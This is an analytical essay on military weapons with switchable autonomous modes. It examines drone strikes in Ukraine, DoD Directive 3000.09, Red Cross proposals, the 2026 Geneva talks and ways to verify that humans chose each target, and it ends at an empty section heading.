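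Some target-lock drones may already have part of the ability to select targets themselves. Lancet's software, for example, may outline vehicles to help the operator choose one. If a drone's software does this, the main thing it lacks is permission to attack targets the operator hasn't chosen, which would make it a strong example of latent autonomy.

The functions also go wrong in different ways. A target-lock drone can drift from the marked object to something beside it, as a Lancet apparently did when it hit a pile of debris. A class-search drone can attack a false match anywhere in its area, so its reliability depends on what else is there. Suppose the area contains *m* real targets, each of which the software recognises with probability *d*, and *n* other objects, each of which it mistakes for a target with probability *f*. If the drone is equally likely to attack any match, the chance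 that it attacks a real target is roughly

*md* / (*md* + *nf*)

Suppose the software recognises an enemy truck 90 per cent of the time and mistakes another object for one 1 per cent of the time. If the area contains one enemy truck and five other objects, there is about a 95 per cent chance that an object the software identifies as an enemy truck is one. With 200 other objects, as at the edge of a town, that chance falls to about 31 per cent, even though the software's error rates are the same.

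### What Ukraine has counted and tested

Ukraine was already using target lock in 2024. Oleksandr Bornyakov, a deputy minister of digital transformation, told a forum in Kraków that operators typically selected the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range at which Russian tactical jammers tend to work. Savage reports this in *Ukraine conflict*, along with Bornyakov's claims that other drones could find tanks by their sound and that one had killed a war criminal by homing in on his voice. Bornyakov seems to have offered no evidence for the killing. If it happened, a person had chosen the victim, but the drone had to identify his voice.

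One target-lock product is the TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. According to RBC-Ukraine, it guides an FPV drone over the last 400 to 500 metres. The outlet cites test data showing that the first ten launches all hit their targets. The company claims the module raises hit rates two to five times.

In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI* that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. (Brave1 is a government-backed organisation that supports defence technology.) The ministry gave neither the starting number nor the number of failed attacks, so the figure shows fast growth but not how common or reliable these strikes are. The ministry also didn't separate target lock from class search. Most of the strikes probably used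 target lock, because it is the only kind of machine vision that either army is known to have used on a large scale.

The ministry also described a test of seven companies' drones. Each drone had to fly 2 km, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The 500-metre minimum matches the near end of the range Bornyakov gave for Russian jammers. Six of the seven companies passed, which required hitting the vehicle at least twice in up to three attempts.

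This is a fairly lenient standard. A drone with a probability *p* of hitting on each attempt passes with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). One that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits three times in four passes about 84 per cent of the time. Six of the seven companies passed, which is about what one would expect if their drones hit three times in four, although seven companies are too few for a precise estimate. As far as the published description shows, none of the drones was tested on a crowded road.

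It is unclear whether the pilot or the software chose the vehicle. According to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026), the drone had to "independently acquire" the target, which suggests that the software found it. But the pilot may have flown the drone to within sight of the vehicle and marked it before handing over control. The result would look the same in either case because there was only one vehicle to hit.

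The ministry insists that a human still makes the decision to strike, and RBC-Ukraine reports that soldiers will decide on each mission whether to use the function. These assurances are weaker than they sound, because deciding to use the function isn't the same as choosing a particular vehicle to strike. A Harpy crew also decides whether to launch, but doesn't choose which radar the weapon attacks.

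It is even harder to tell whether a person or software chooses the targets of Ukraine's longer-range drones. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, describes Ukraine launching hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and using AI to direct them on to military targets as they find them. That sounds like class search, but an operator could still approve each attack through a satellite or relayed link. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks operators will remain necessary, partly because an error during a long autonomous flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

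### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing Molniya drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front line. One failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

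A New York Times investigation published on 24 August found that operators had sent the drone to the station and that its software had then chosen what to hit, most likely propane tanks. Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage inferred this, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside. The data was not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code showing which kinds of object its developers had trained it to attack.

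As with Lancet, neither the computer nor the target classes alone would show that the drones were meant to act on targets by themselves, since both could be there to help an operator. But these drones had no radio link, and so no operator to help. A drone without an antenna may be flying to fixed coordinates, but then it is hard to see why the developers would have included target classes unless the drone was meant to act on them by itself.

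The evidence still has some gaps. Meduza notes that Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones, which had largely survived, and that the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators recovered readable modules both from the attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider mentions computers only in the wreckage of other drones. Part of the case may therefore depend on assuming that the fatal drone was like the others. That seems reasonable for drones of the same model in the same group, particularly as Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July. The Insider reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin, but Nvidia did not verify what the software did.

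Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone using fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said, "Machines are making decisions to strike." Both accepted the finding, but neither statement is independent evidence about the drone's software.

Accounts differ on how much the software decided, and it may have decided little. Tom's Hardware says it selected the "final aim point". If the station was the target, people had chosen it, and the software only chose which part to hit, much as Brimstone picks a point on a vehicle. Hindustan Times, however, reports that operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, similarly writes that the operators "selected a target category,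 not a victim".

The best way to decide between these descriptions is to ask whether the drone would have attacked a propane tank it recognised behind a house on the way to the station. If so, the operators had given it little more than a place to start looking; otherwise, they had largely chosen the target themselves. The published accounts don't establish how tightly the operators had limited the search. A choice between several tanks at the station would still count as an autonomous engagement under the definitions used here, though with much less freedom than a Harpy has.

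The three civilians died when the drone hit a building on the way to whatever target its software had chosen. It would have hit the building even if the software had recognised the tanks perfectly. An operator with live video might have seen the building and steered round it, so the missing link may have mattered more for steering the drone than for choosing its target. But jamming could have cut an operator's link at the same moment, and a drone with target-lock software that was no better at avoiding buildings would have hit the same wall. People had also decided to send explosives to a petrol station beside an apartment building.

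### No human-controlled mode to return to

The crew of a drone without an antenna cannot switch it to human control after launch, because the drone cannot receive commands. By contrast, an Aegis captain can turn the firing key back to red, and a Patriot crew can return to semi-automatic mode. Giving the drone a human-controlled mode would require new hardware, not just a different setting.

For most of a target-lock drone's flight, the operator has a radio link and can wait, choose another target or fly the drone away. If the link fails before the operator has marked a target, the drone has no approved target to attack. If it fails afterwards, nobody can stop the drone, as with class search, but the operator's information is only seconds old. With class search, the operator made the last decision at launch, and the area may have changed a good deal since then.

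Besides resisting jamming, a drone that works without a radio link gives the enemy no signal that could reveal its operator's location, and one person can launch several without flying each of them. These advantages help explain why an army might accept less control over the final choice of target.

### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have used class search to kill people in a test near Bakhmut and neighbouring Chasiv Yar, which Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian company Aero Center, described to New Scientist in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom places it during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, which would fit 2023 better.

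According to Glavcom, the testers sent ten quadcopters to search a set section of the front in "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack anything their software recognised. The drones flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switched entirely to autonomous control. People had chosen the area, time and mode, but after that the operators had no video and could not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

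The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. Nobody recorded the attack. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck in the area, and the testers inferred that the quadcopters had hit them. That may well be right, but the inspection could not show what each drone had attacked, and artillery or other drones could have caused some of the damage on such a heavily contested part of the front. It also could not show whether any of the dead had already been wounded or were trying to surrender when they were hit. Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones, has an interest in presenting them as effective.

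AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. According to Glavcom, he said this is because the Ukrainian defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. The government requires a person to identify and confirm the target, although it is discussing with companies whether to relax the rule. If the account is accurate, these drones had latent autonomy after the test, because they had an autonomous mode that only an official rule kept crews from using.

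The ban may have exceptions. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukraine spent recent months testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. According to Censor.NET, he said the drones attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's assurance in September that a human makes the decision, unless that assurance covers only ordinary operations or treats the decision to launch as the human decision.

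### The ALMA demonstration

In January 2026 a drone on a Swedish test range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone came from ALMA, a loitering-munition programme run by BAE Systems Bofors, and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the software. The evidence for the strike comes from TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, which notes that BAE's release about the event doesn't mention the strike.

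People set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it, but TechRadar writes that no human was involved in selecting and attacking the vehicle. A pilot was on standby and the connection to the drone stayed on throughout, so the pilot could presumably have taken over, which would put a human on the loop. The operators near Bakhmut could not intervene once the quadcopters had begun their search.

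The ranking matters because software that recognises several objects needs a way to decide which to attack. An engineering vehicle might be a more valuable target than a truck, but the ranking would not help if the software had misclassified an ambulance as a truck. A test range presents few such cases. The demonstration showed that the software could choose a target on board, but because the link was working, it did not show how safely the drone would behave if the link failed.

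### Autonomy levels on sale

The American company Latent AI sells software that runs on small drones. Its undated brochure, *Latent Field Tactical Suite*, describes three modes. In the first, the operator keeps flying while the software follows an object the operator has selected. In the other two, which need no radio link, the software either completes the final approach to a target the operator has locked or carries out a "fully autonomous engagement".

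This is a maker's claim, and the brochure gives no test results. It describes the final approach to a locked target as "available today" but doesn't describe fully autonomous engagement that way. If all three modes work as advertised, a buyer who wants only target lock would still own a drone that could choose its own targets. The brochure doesn't explain who can unlock that mode or whether an operator can leave it during a flight.

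Latent AI also advertises that operators can adjust the recognition software in the field "in minutes", without a data scientist. An army could use this to correct errors or to keep up with an enemy's changing camouflage. But the changes could also alter what the drone treats as a target, so a drone that had passed its tests might, in the fully autonomous mode, attack using target classes that nobody had tested.

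## How rules classify a weapon whose autonomy is a setting

A rule on autonomous weapons can apply to what a weapon is able to do, or to how people set and use it. The distinction makes little difference for a weapon with only one mode. But a Brimstone missile can search for vehicles by itself and still be used only with laser guidance for its whole service life, so a rule about ability would cover it and a rule about use might not. American policy, the Red Cross's proposals and the treaty talks in Geneva all mix the two kinds of rule.

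### Ability and intention in Directive 3000.09

The most detailed public rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The Federation of American Scientists quoted almost the same words when the 2012 version came out.

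The word "can" means the definition depends on what a weapon is able to do. Operator-supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This part of the definition is about design, so a gun could count as operator-supervised even if its supervisor was too slow to stop the first wrong shot.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends instead on its intended use. Such a weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank targets and time the shot, as long as the operator still decides what to attack.

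The 2023 version also defines a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this the most significant clarification in the new directive. Under this definition, a missile counts as semi-autonomous if a crew selects the formation and the missile selects a tank within it.

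### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and since 2023 any one of the officials involved can request the waiver.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no "modes of operation in which they are intended to function" autonomously. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they select only "materiel" targets and defend crewed ships and vehicles, or occupied bases, against attacks that are time-critical or arrive in overwhelming numbers. Scharre explains "materiel" as objects such as aircraft, vehicles and missiles, not people. A crewed aircraft counts as materiel, so the exemption would cover a weapon aimed at jets like the Tornado that Patriot shot down,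 but not a sentry gun that fires at people by itself.

The 2023 version widened the exemption to cover supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre notes that the Pentagon could now put a supervised Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval, and that the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks wouldn't apply. With nobody on board to turn a key, the supervisor would depend on a data link that an enemy might jam.

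The table applies the directive to three weapons. Brimstone is British and Mini Harpy is Israeli, so for those two the table shows only how the Pentagon would probably treat them if it bought them.

| Weapon and setting | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, when used for local defence |
| Brimstone, laser only | Outside the directive, as a manually guided munition | No |
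| Brimstone, radar search for a known group of tanks | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Brimstone, radar search of an area that may contain tanks | Autonomous | Yes |
| Mini Harpy, operator approves each attack | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Mini Harpy, fully autonomous | Autonomous | Yes |

The Pentagon approves weapons rather than individual shots. If it wanted Brimstone only to search an area that might contain tanks, the missile would need senior review despite its laser guidance. The attack at Sebha, on a group of vehicles NATO had already located, would probably have counted as semi-autonomous.

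Mini Harpy is harder to classify if a buyer gets both modes and promises to use only the one with an operator. Scharre thinks that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go to review. That is slightly too strong for his examples, Aegis and Patriot, because their automatic modes may fit the local-defence exemption. A buyer might reply that it doesn't intend to use the autonomous mode, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. Scharre's reading seems to me to fit the wording better, since a mode that the maker sells as "fully autonomous" is intended to function autonomously whether or not anybody plans to select it. But this argument depends on the word "intended", which the Pentagon's lawyers might read differently.

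### Changing a weapon already in service

A new autonomous mode for an existing weapon needs senior review unless it fits one of the exemptions. An autonomous weapon that has already passed needs another review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside the original approval. This would matter for drones like those Latent AI advertises, whose users can alter the recognition software in the field. Correcting an error in how the software recognises tanks might fall within the original approval, but extending it to recognise pickup trucks probably would not.

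The directive is less clear about an autonomous mode that was built into a weapon from the start but that operators were ordered not to use. A commander can lift that order without anyone modifying the weapon. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons should then no longer apply, but the Pentagon only has to document that a weapon is exempt before development and before fielding, and the order might be lifted years later.

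Deveraux (2026) argues in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College study, that the directive sets out how to develop autonomous weapons but gives commanders little guidance on when, where and how to use them. He proposes trained staff, clear authority to launch, a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and investigations when something goes wrong. Rules like these would apply directly to the choice of mode.

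Deveraux also argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where to use it. This is reasonable as a point about responsibility, but if every weapon has a human in the loop, the phrase no longer distinguishes a Phalanx in manual mode from one in automatic mode, and commanders would need another way to say which mode they had authorised.

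### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. CSIS reports that the memorandum also requires a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter that a hurried update could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire, and asked how the new version would prevent it. His concern fits Patriot's friendly-fire record in 2003.

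Other American policy is moving towards more automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April. The doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx does both in automatic mode, so the statement can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older weapons that work by simple rules.

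CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. Otherwise, a gun that fires only on a remote command might be classified as semi-autonomous even when software sends the command, although the gun and the software together make an autonomous weapon.

### The Red Cross's limits on targets

The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The Turkish outlet Anews explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The definition covers Phalanx in automatic mode, a Brimstone area search and Mini Harpy's autonomous option, but not the same weapons when a person chooses each target.

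In a paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2026) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". It would allow other autonomous weapons to target only "military objectives by nature". The law of war also lets armies attack objects that are military only because of their use, location or purpose. A tank is a military objective by nature, while a civilian lorry carrying ammunition is a military objective because of its use. Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous weapon could attack the tank but not the lorry.

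Phalanx passes this test when it fires at missiles. A crew could send Brimstone to search for armoured vehicles, but not for pickup trucks, even if insurgents were driving them.

Under the proposal, Mini Harpy could use its radar receiver to hunt for military air-defence radars if it could tell them from airport radars. Its camera is more of a problem, because IAI advertises attacks on "targets of all types", and many types of target are military only when somebody uses them for military purposes. The proposal would also rule out sending a drone to find and attack propane tanks, which were probably the target class in Zaporizhzhia.

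The words "designed or used" could extend the ban on targeting people to a mode that nobody switches on. DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II to fire at people by itself, so the ban might cover the gun even though its users reportedly keep a person in the loop. A government could object that the gun isn't an autonomous weapon while it is set that way. Removing the automatic modes would settle the question in a way that a promise not to use them would not.

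The Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. Since 2021, it has called for limits on how long and over what area the autonomous weapons it wouldn't ban may operate. A Brimstone that searches for a few seconds would meet such limits more easily than a Mini Harpy that circles for an hour.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years working on "elements of an instrument", the possible contents of an agreement that might or might not be legally binding.

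GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. As in the American definition, "can" suggests that classification depends on what the weapon is able to do. Read literally, the definition would cover a Phalanx even in manual mode. But a government could argue that a weapon in manual mode can't engage without intervention until somebody changes the setting.

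The experts adopted their final text by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026, and it may differ from the December wording. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that one rights group considered the definition watered down. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text keeps a description of autonomous weapons, restricts those that cannot comply with the law of war, and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement.

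Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for changes that weakened the text. States removed references to predictability, reliability and ethics, and to the design and development of weapons. The last cut matters most for weapons with selectable modes because, if a future agreement covered only use, a state could build and buy a weapon with an automatic mode and would have to answer only for what happened when it used that mode.

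States also disagree about what human control and judgement require. In a United Nations transcript of the session, Turkey's delegate says that these terms create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Under that interpretation, a person could exercise judgement by setting Brimstone's search box or switching Phalanx to automatic. Reuters reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement, which is consistent with its own directive requiring only "appropriate levels" of it.

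Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, pressed states to begin treaty negotiations after the session. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. By Human Rights Watch's count, 76 states supported negotiations in September, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations.

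Before the convention's review conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The American and Russian governments prefer national guidelines. Because the convention works by consensus, majority support wasn't enough.

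On 21 November the conference agreed to a compromise under which the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, then recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The Red Cross called the compromise a missed opportunity. Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the General Assembly, where a single country can't block a decision, but a treaty made there would bind only the countries that joined it.

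### Britain's requirement that people choose targets

British defence officials are considering whether to drop a requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

It is also unclear how strict the requirement is. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI called for "context-appropriate human involvement", which need not mean that a person picks every target. If the rule required that, it would already forbid Brimstone's area search, which the RAF kept after adding the laser. If a person only had to choose a group of vehicles or a search area, Britain could use the mode without changing the rule. The change might then matter more for drones that search for longer, or in places where the crew knows less about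 what is there.

### Which modes a legal review covers

Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the Red Cross's commentary, the state should consider the weapon's normal, expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

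A review therefore has to cover the modes the state expects to use, but not necessarily every mode in the weapon. Still, a state would struggle to dismiss the use of an advertised mode as misuse. Lawyers reviewing a Mini Harpy with both modes could assess the autonomous one, or approve the weapon on condition that crews don't select that mode. If the army later wanted to lift the condition, the lawyers would need to review the weapon again, because they wouldn't have assessed how it searches or what it might hit in autonomous mode.

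Aegis shows the limits of reviewing a weapon in advance. Lawyers can examine how its Auto-Special mode works, but not every doctrine statement a captain may write years later.

For weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding. A September 2026 order, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, may make legal reviews of counter-drone weapons much faster. Under the order, lawyers should finish them within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The order also forbids a repeat safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Switching from manual to automatic fire could well create new risk without any change to the equipment, but a repeat review would be allowed only if officials treat the change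 of mode as a material change.

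## What the modes change and what they leave in place

Whether a change of mode is material depends on how much of the attack it alters. When a Phalanx crew switches from manual to automatic, the computer takes over only the decision to fire, and it is just as likely to pick a wrong target in either mode. When an aircrew chooses an area search for Brimstone instead of laser guidance, the missile also takes over identifying and selecting the target, and the crew can no longer divert it.

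The table compares the eight cases. Several entries for the sentry guns, Lancet and the attack drones are best guesses from incomplete evidence.

| Weapon | Location of the setting | Who can change it, and how fast | What a person decides | Target profile | Area and time left to the machine | Could an outsider see the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Console, doctrine statements and firing key | Captain or a delegated officer, in seconds | Each shot or, in Auto-Special, the conditions for firing | Conditions the crew writes, such as speed, height and identity | The sector in the statement, while it is active | No |
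| Phalanx | Panel or ship's command system | Operator, in seconds | Whether to fire at the computer's choice, or whether to stop the gun | Approach, path and speed | A few kilometres around the ship, while automatic mode is on | No |
| Patriot | Control van | Crew, under orders, in seconds | Whether to fire, or whether to stop the system firing | Flight profile and lack of an IFF reply | The battery's airspace, while automatic mode is on | No |
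| Korean sentry guns | Super aEgis II: the gun's settings. SGR-A1: probably no automatic mode | Probably the user, speed unknown | Each shot, or only when to switch the gun on or stop it | A person's heat and motion | The ground within range, while the gun is on | No |
| Brimstone | Cockpit | Aircrew, until launch | The vehicle, or a search area | A vehicle's radar signature | A search box, for seconds | Sometimes, since a large salvo suggests radar |
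| Harpy family | The version bought; for Mini Harpy, possibly a choice before flight | Mostly the buyer, at purchase | Harpy: an area and radar types. Harop: each target. Mini Harpy: either | Radar signals, camera images or both | Harpy: up to 9 hours. Harop: the dive. Mini Harpy: 60 to 80 minutes | Harpy and Harop, yes, by their shape. Mini Harpy, no |
| Lancet | The maker's software | Probably only the maker | The target | The marked object, perhaps also vehicle types | The last part of the flight | Only from readable software |
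| Attack drones in Ukraine | Software, and sometimes the lack of an antenna | Crew or maker, before launch | One object, or an area and a class of object | The marked object, or a class of object | The last few hundred metres, or a search area for minutes | Partly, since a missing antenna is strong evidence |

The times for the air-defence weapons can mislead, because a single Phalanx engagement lasts seconds but the gun may stay in automatic mode for hours. Drone Wars UK notes that the surroundings can change in that time, and that a weapon may engage several targets before anybody intervenes. The gun is therefore closer to a Harpy than to a Brimstone in how outdated the operator's information may be when it fires. For example, a captain who switches the gun to automatic at dawn and leaves it there until noon is relying on what he knew about the air traffic at dawn, unless somebody keeps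 checking.

### Kinds of latent autonomy

Latent autonomy can mean a mode that an operator can switch on from a console, but it can also mean software that is still unfinished. How soon and how safely an army could use it depends on stored target data, training, testing, permission and a way to recognise friendly forces.

The crew of an Aegis ship, a Phalanx or a Patriot battery can select a tested automatic mode at once, but preparing to use it takes much longer. An Aegis captain needs doctrine statements that suit the local traffic, a working IFF set and sailors who know what will happen when someone turns the key. Phalanx has built-in limits, but it doesn't appear to query IFF, so someone has to keep friendly aircraft away or block its fire when they approach. Getting permission is usually easier, because someone on the spot can give it. In 2003 a Patriot commander apparently gave an order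 without realising that it would let the launchers fire.

With Brimstone and perhaps Mini Harpy, the crew chooses the mode before launch. Brimstone needs the radar signatures of the vehicles it will attack. Published descriptions mention no identification friend or foe (IFF) system, so planners have to set the search box to exclude friendly vehicles, and they need recent information about who is inside it. The RAF tested all the attack modes in 2005, and permission to use them depends on rules of engagement that a government can change at short notice. For Mini Harpy, an army would also want test results for the camera and might need IAI's help to unlock the autonomous mode.

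An army that wanted to restore automatic fire on the Super aEgis II might only need to change a setting, or might need a code from DODAAM. It would then have to find out how often the gun misidentifies a guard as an intruder at that base. People carry no transponders to identify them, so the surest protection is to keep guards and everyone else out of the area. The quadcopters from the reported test near Bakhmut are in a similar position, except that a ministry's ban restricts their autonomous mode.

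On present evidence, Lancet has no autonomous mode to unlock, and calling such an ability "latent" overstates how close it is. To add one, ZALA would have to write a rule for choosing between the vehicles that the software recognises, and let that choice start a dive. It would need images of enemy vehicles under camouflage and in different seasons, and also of Russian vehicles, because both armies drive some of the same types. It would then have to test the system and train crews.

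### Checking attacks instead of weapons

Most of these differences are invisible from outside, which is a problem for any treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remotely controlled ones. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) tried to solve this problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Both belong to ICRAC, a group of scientists and other experts who want limits on military robots. They point out that if a permitted weapon already finds, tracks and ranks targets, making it autonomous could require only a change to a software setting. Inspectors could hardly prove that no such setting exists, and armies would consider the search far too intrusive.

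*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. A weapon's engagement mode is harder to verify because it is a software setting, which emits no comparable signal.

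Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose checking each attack. The operator's console would record the video and data on the screen, a view of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. A tamper-proof device would then compute a "hash" of the record, a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone changed even one bit. The device would store the hash with the time of the command, and inspectors would collect the hashes during visits. The army would keep the records themselves, so its tactics would stay secret. A second device, on the weapon, would record when the weapon fired. If somebody later suspected that the weapon had chosen its own target, a treaty organisation could ask for the record and check it against the hash.

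Suppose an army claims that an operator marked a truck at 14:02:10 and that a drone hit it at 14:02:31. The record should show the truck on the screen, the operator using the controls and a command at 14:02:10. If the command came after the drone had begun its attack, or if there is no record, the army's claim is doubtful.

This kind of record would work best for a sentry gun, which survives its own attacks. A Lancet or an FPV drone would destroy the device it carried, leaving only the console's half of the evidence. Jamming might also block the code that the console would send to the weapon by radio, so an attack on a properly marked target could look suspicious. For Brimstone, the record would have to include the guidance mode and the search box, because a launch command alone proves only that a person launched the missile.

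The bigger difficulty is that records only show past use, so an army could keep perfect records for years and still switch modes on the first day of a war. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, reply that records, routine inspections and national intelligence together should make cheating too risky for an uncertain gain. That seems plausible in peacetime, but a government that thinks it is about to lose a war may care much less about a later inquiry.

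Their treaty would exempt some supervised defences, such as those that shoot down missiles and shells aimed at inhabited places. Even these would have to wait for a human decision if there was time for one, and could fire by themselves only when safety required it. On NavWeaps' figures, a missile flying at 300 metres a second takes about 18 seconds to get from the range at which Phalanx ranks threats to the range at which it engages them, and one flying at 850 metres a second takes six or seven. The operator could approve or refuse during that time, and the gun would act alone only if the operator didn't respond. Neither of the published Phalanx modes works like this. Such a mode seems like a good idea, because it would give an attentive operator a real choice and still protect a ship like the Stark, whose operator had left his post.

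### Is an untested mode a usable one?

An army gains little from a software switch to autonomous mode if it doesn't know what the weapon will then attack. A sensible commander would hesitate to use an untested mode near friendly troops. Gubrud and Altmann accept much of this objection. They expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing under autonomous control, on a scale that would be hard to hide.

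The objection doesn't apply to Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot or Brimstone, whose autonomous modes are long past that stage. It is strongest for Lancet and some of the drones, but even there its strength depends on how many mistakes an army will tolerate. The Pentagon rejected LOCAAS even after successful tests, while testers near Bakhmut tried out their quadcopters on the front line, if Kokhanovskyy's account is right.

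An army can also test much of an autonomous mode without switching it on. If the software suggests targets and operators accept or reject them, every attack under human control adds to the test results. After *n* suggestions without a mistake, the army can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*, because a weapon with that error rate would make no mistakes in *n* suggestions only about 5 per cent of the time. Three hundred correct suggestions in a row would therefore give about 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. Outsiders would see only ordinary operator-guided attacks, which makes testing less likely to reveal a secret programme.

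However, that figure would hold only in similar conditions, and operators tend to fly drones to places where they already expect enemy vehicles. Conditions matter especially for software that has learned from examples. ARI, an American advocacy group, contrasts such software with the fixed rules in Aegis and Patriot, whose behaviour engineers can trace. It says a model trained on overhead images of Houston, for example, would do badly over Germany because the landscape is different. Phalanx measures a missile's speed the same way in any ocean, so its test results should carry over better. But fixed rules can also fail in unfamiliar surroundings, as Patriot's did with the Tornado.

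### What an approval is worth

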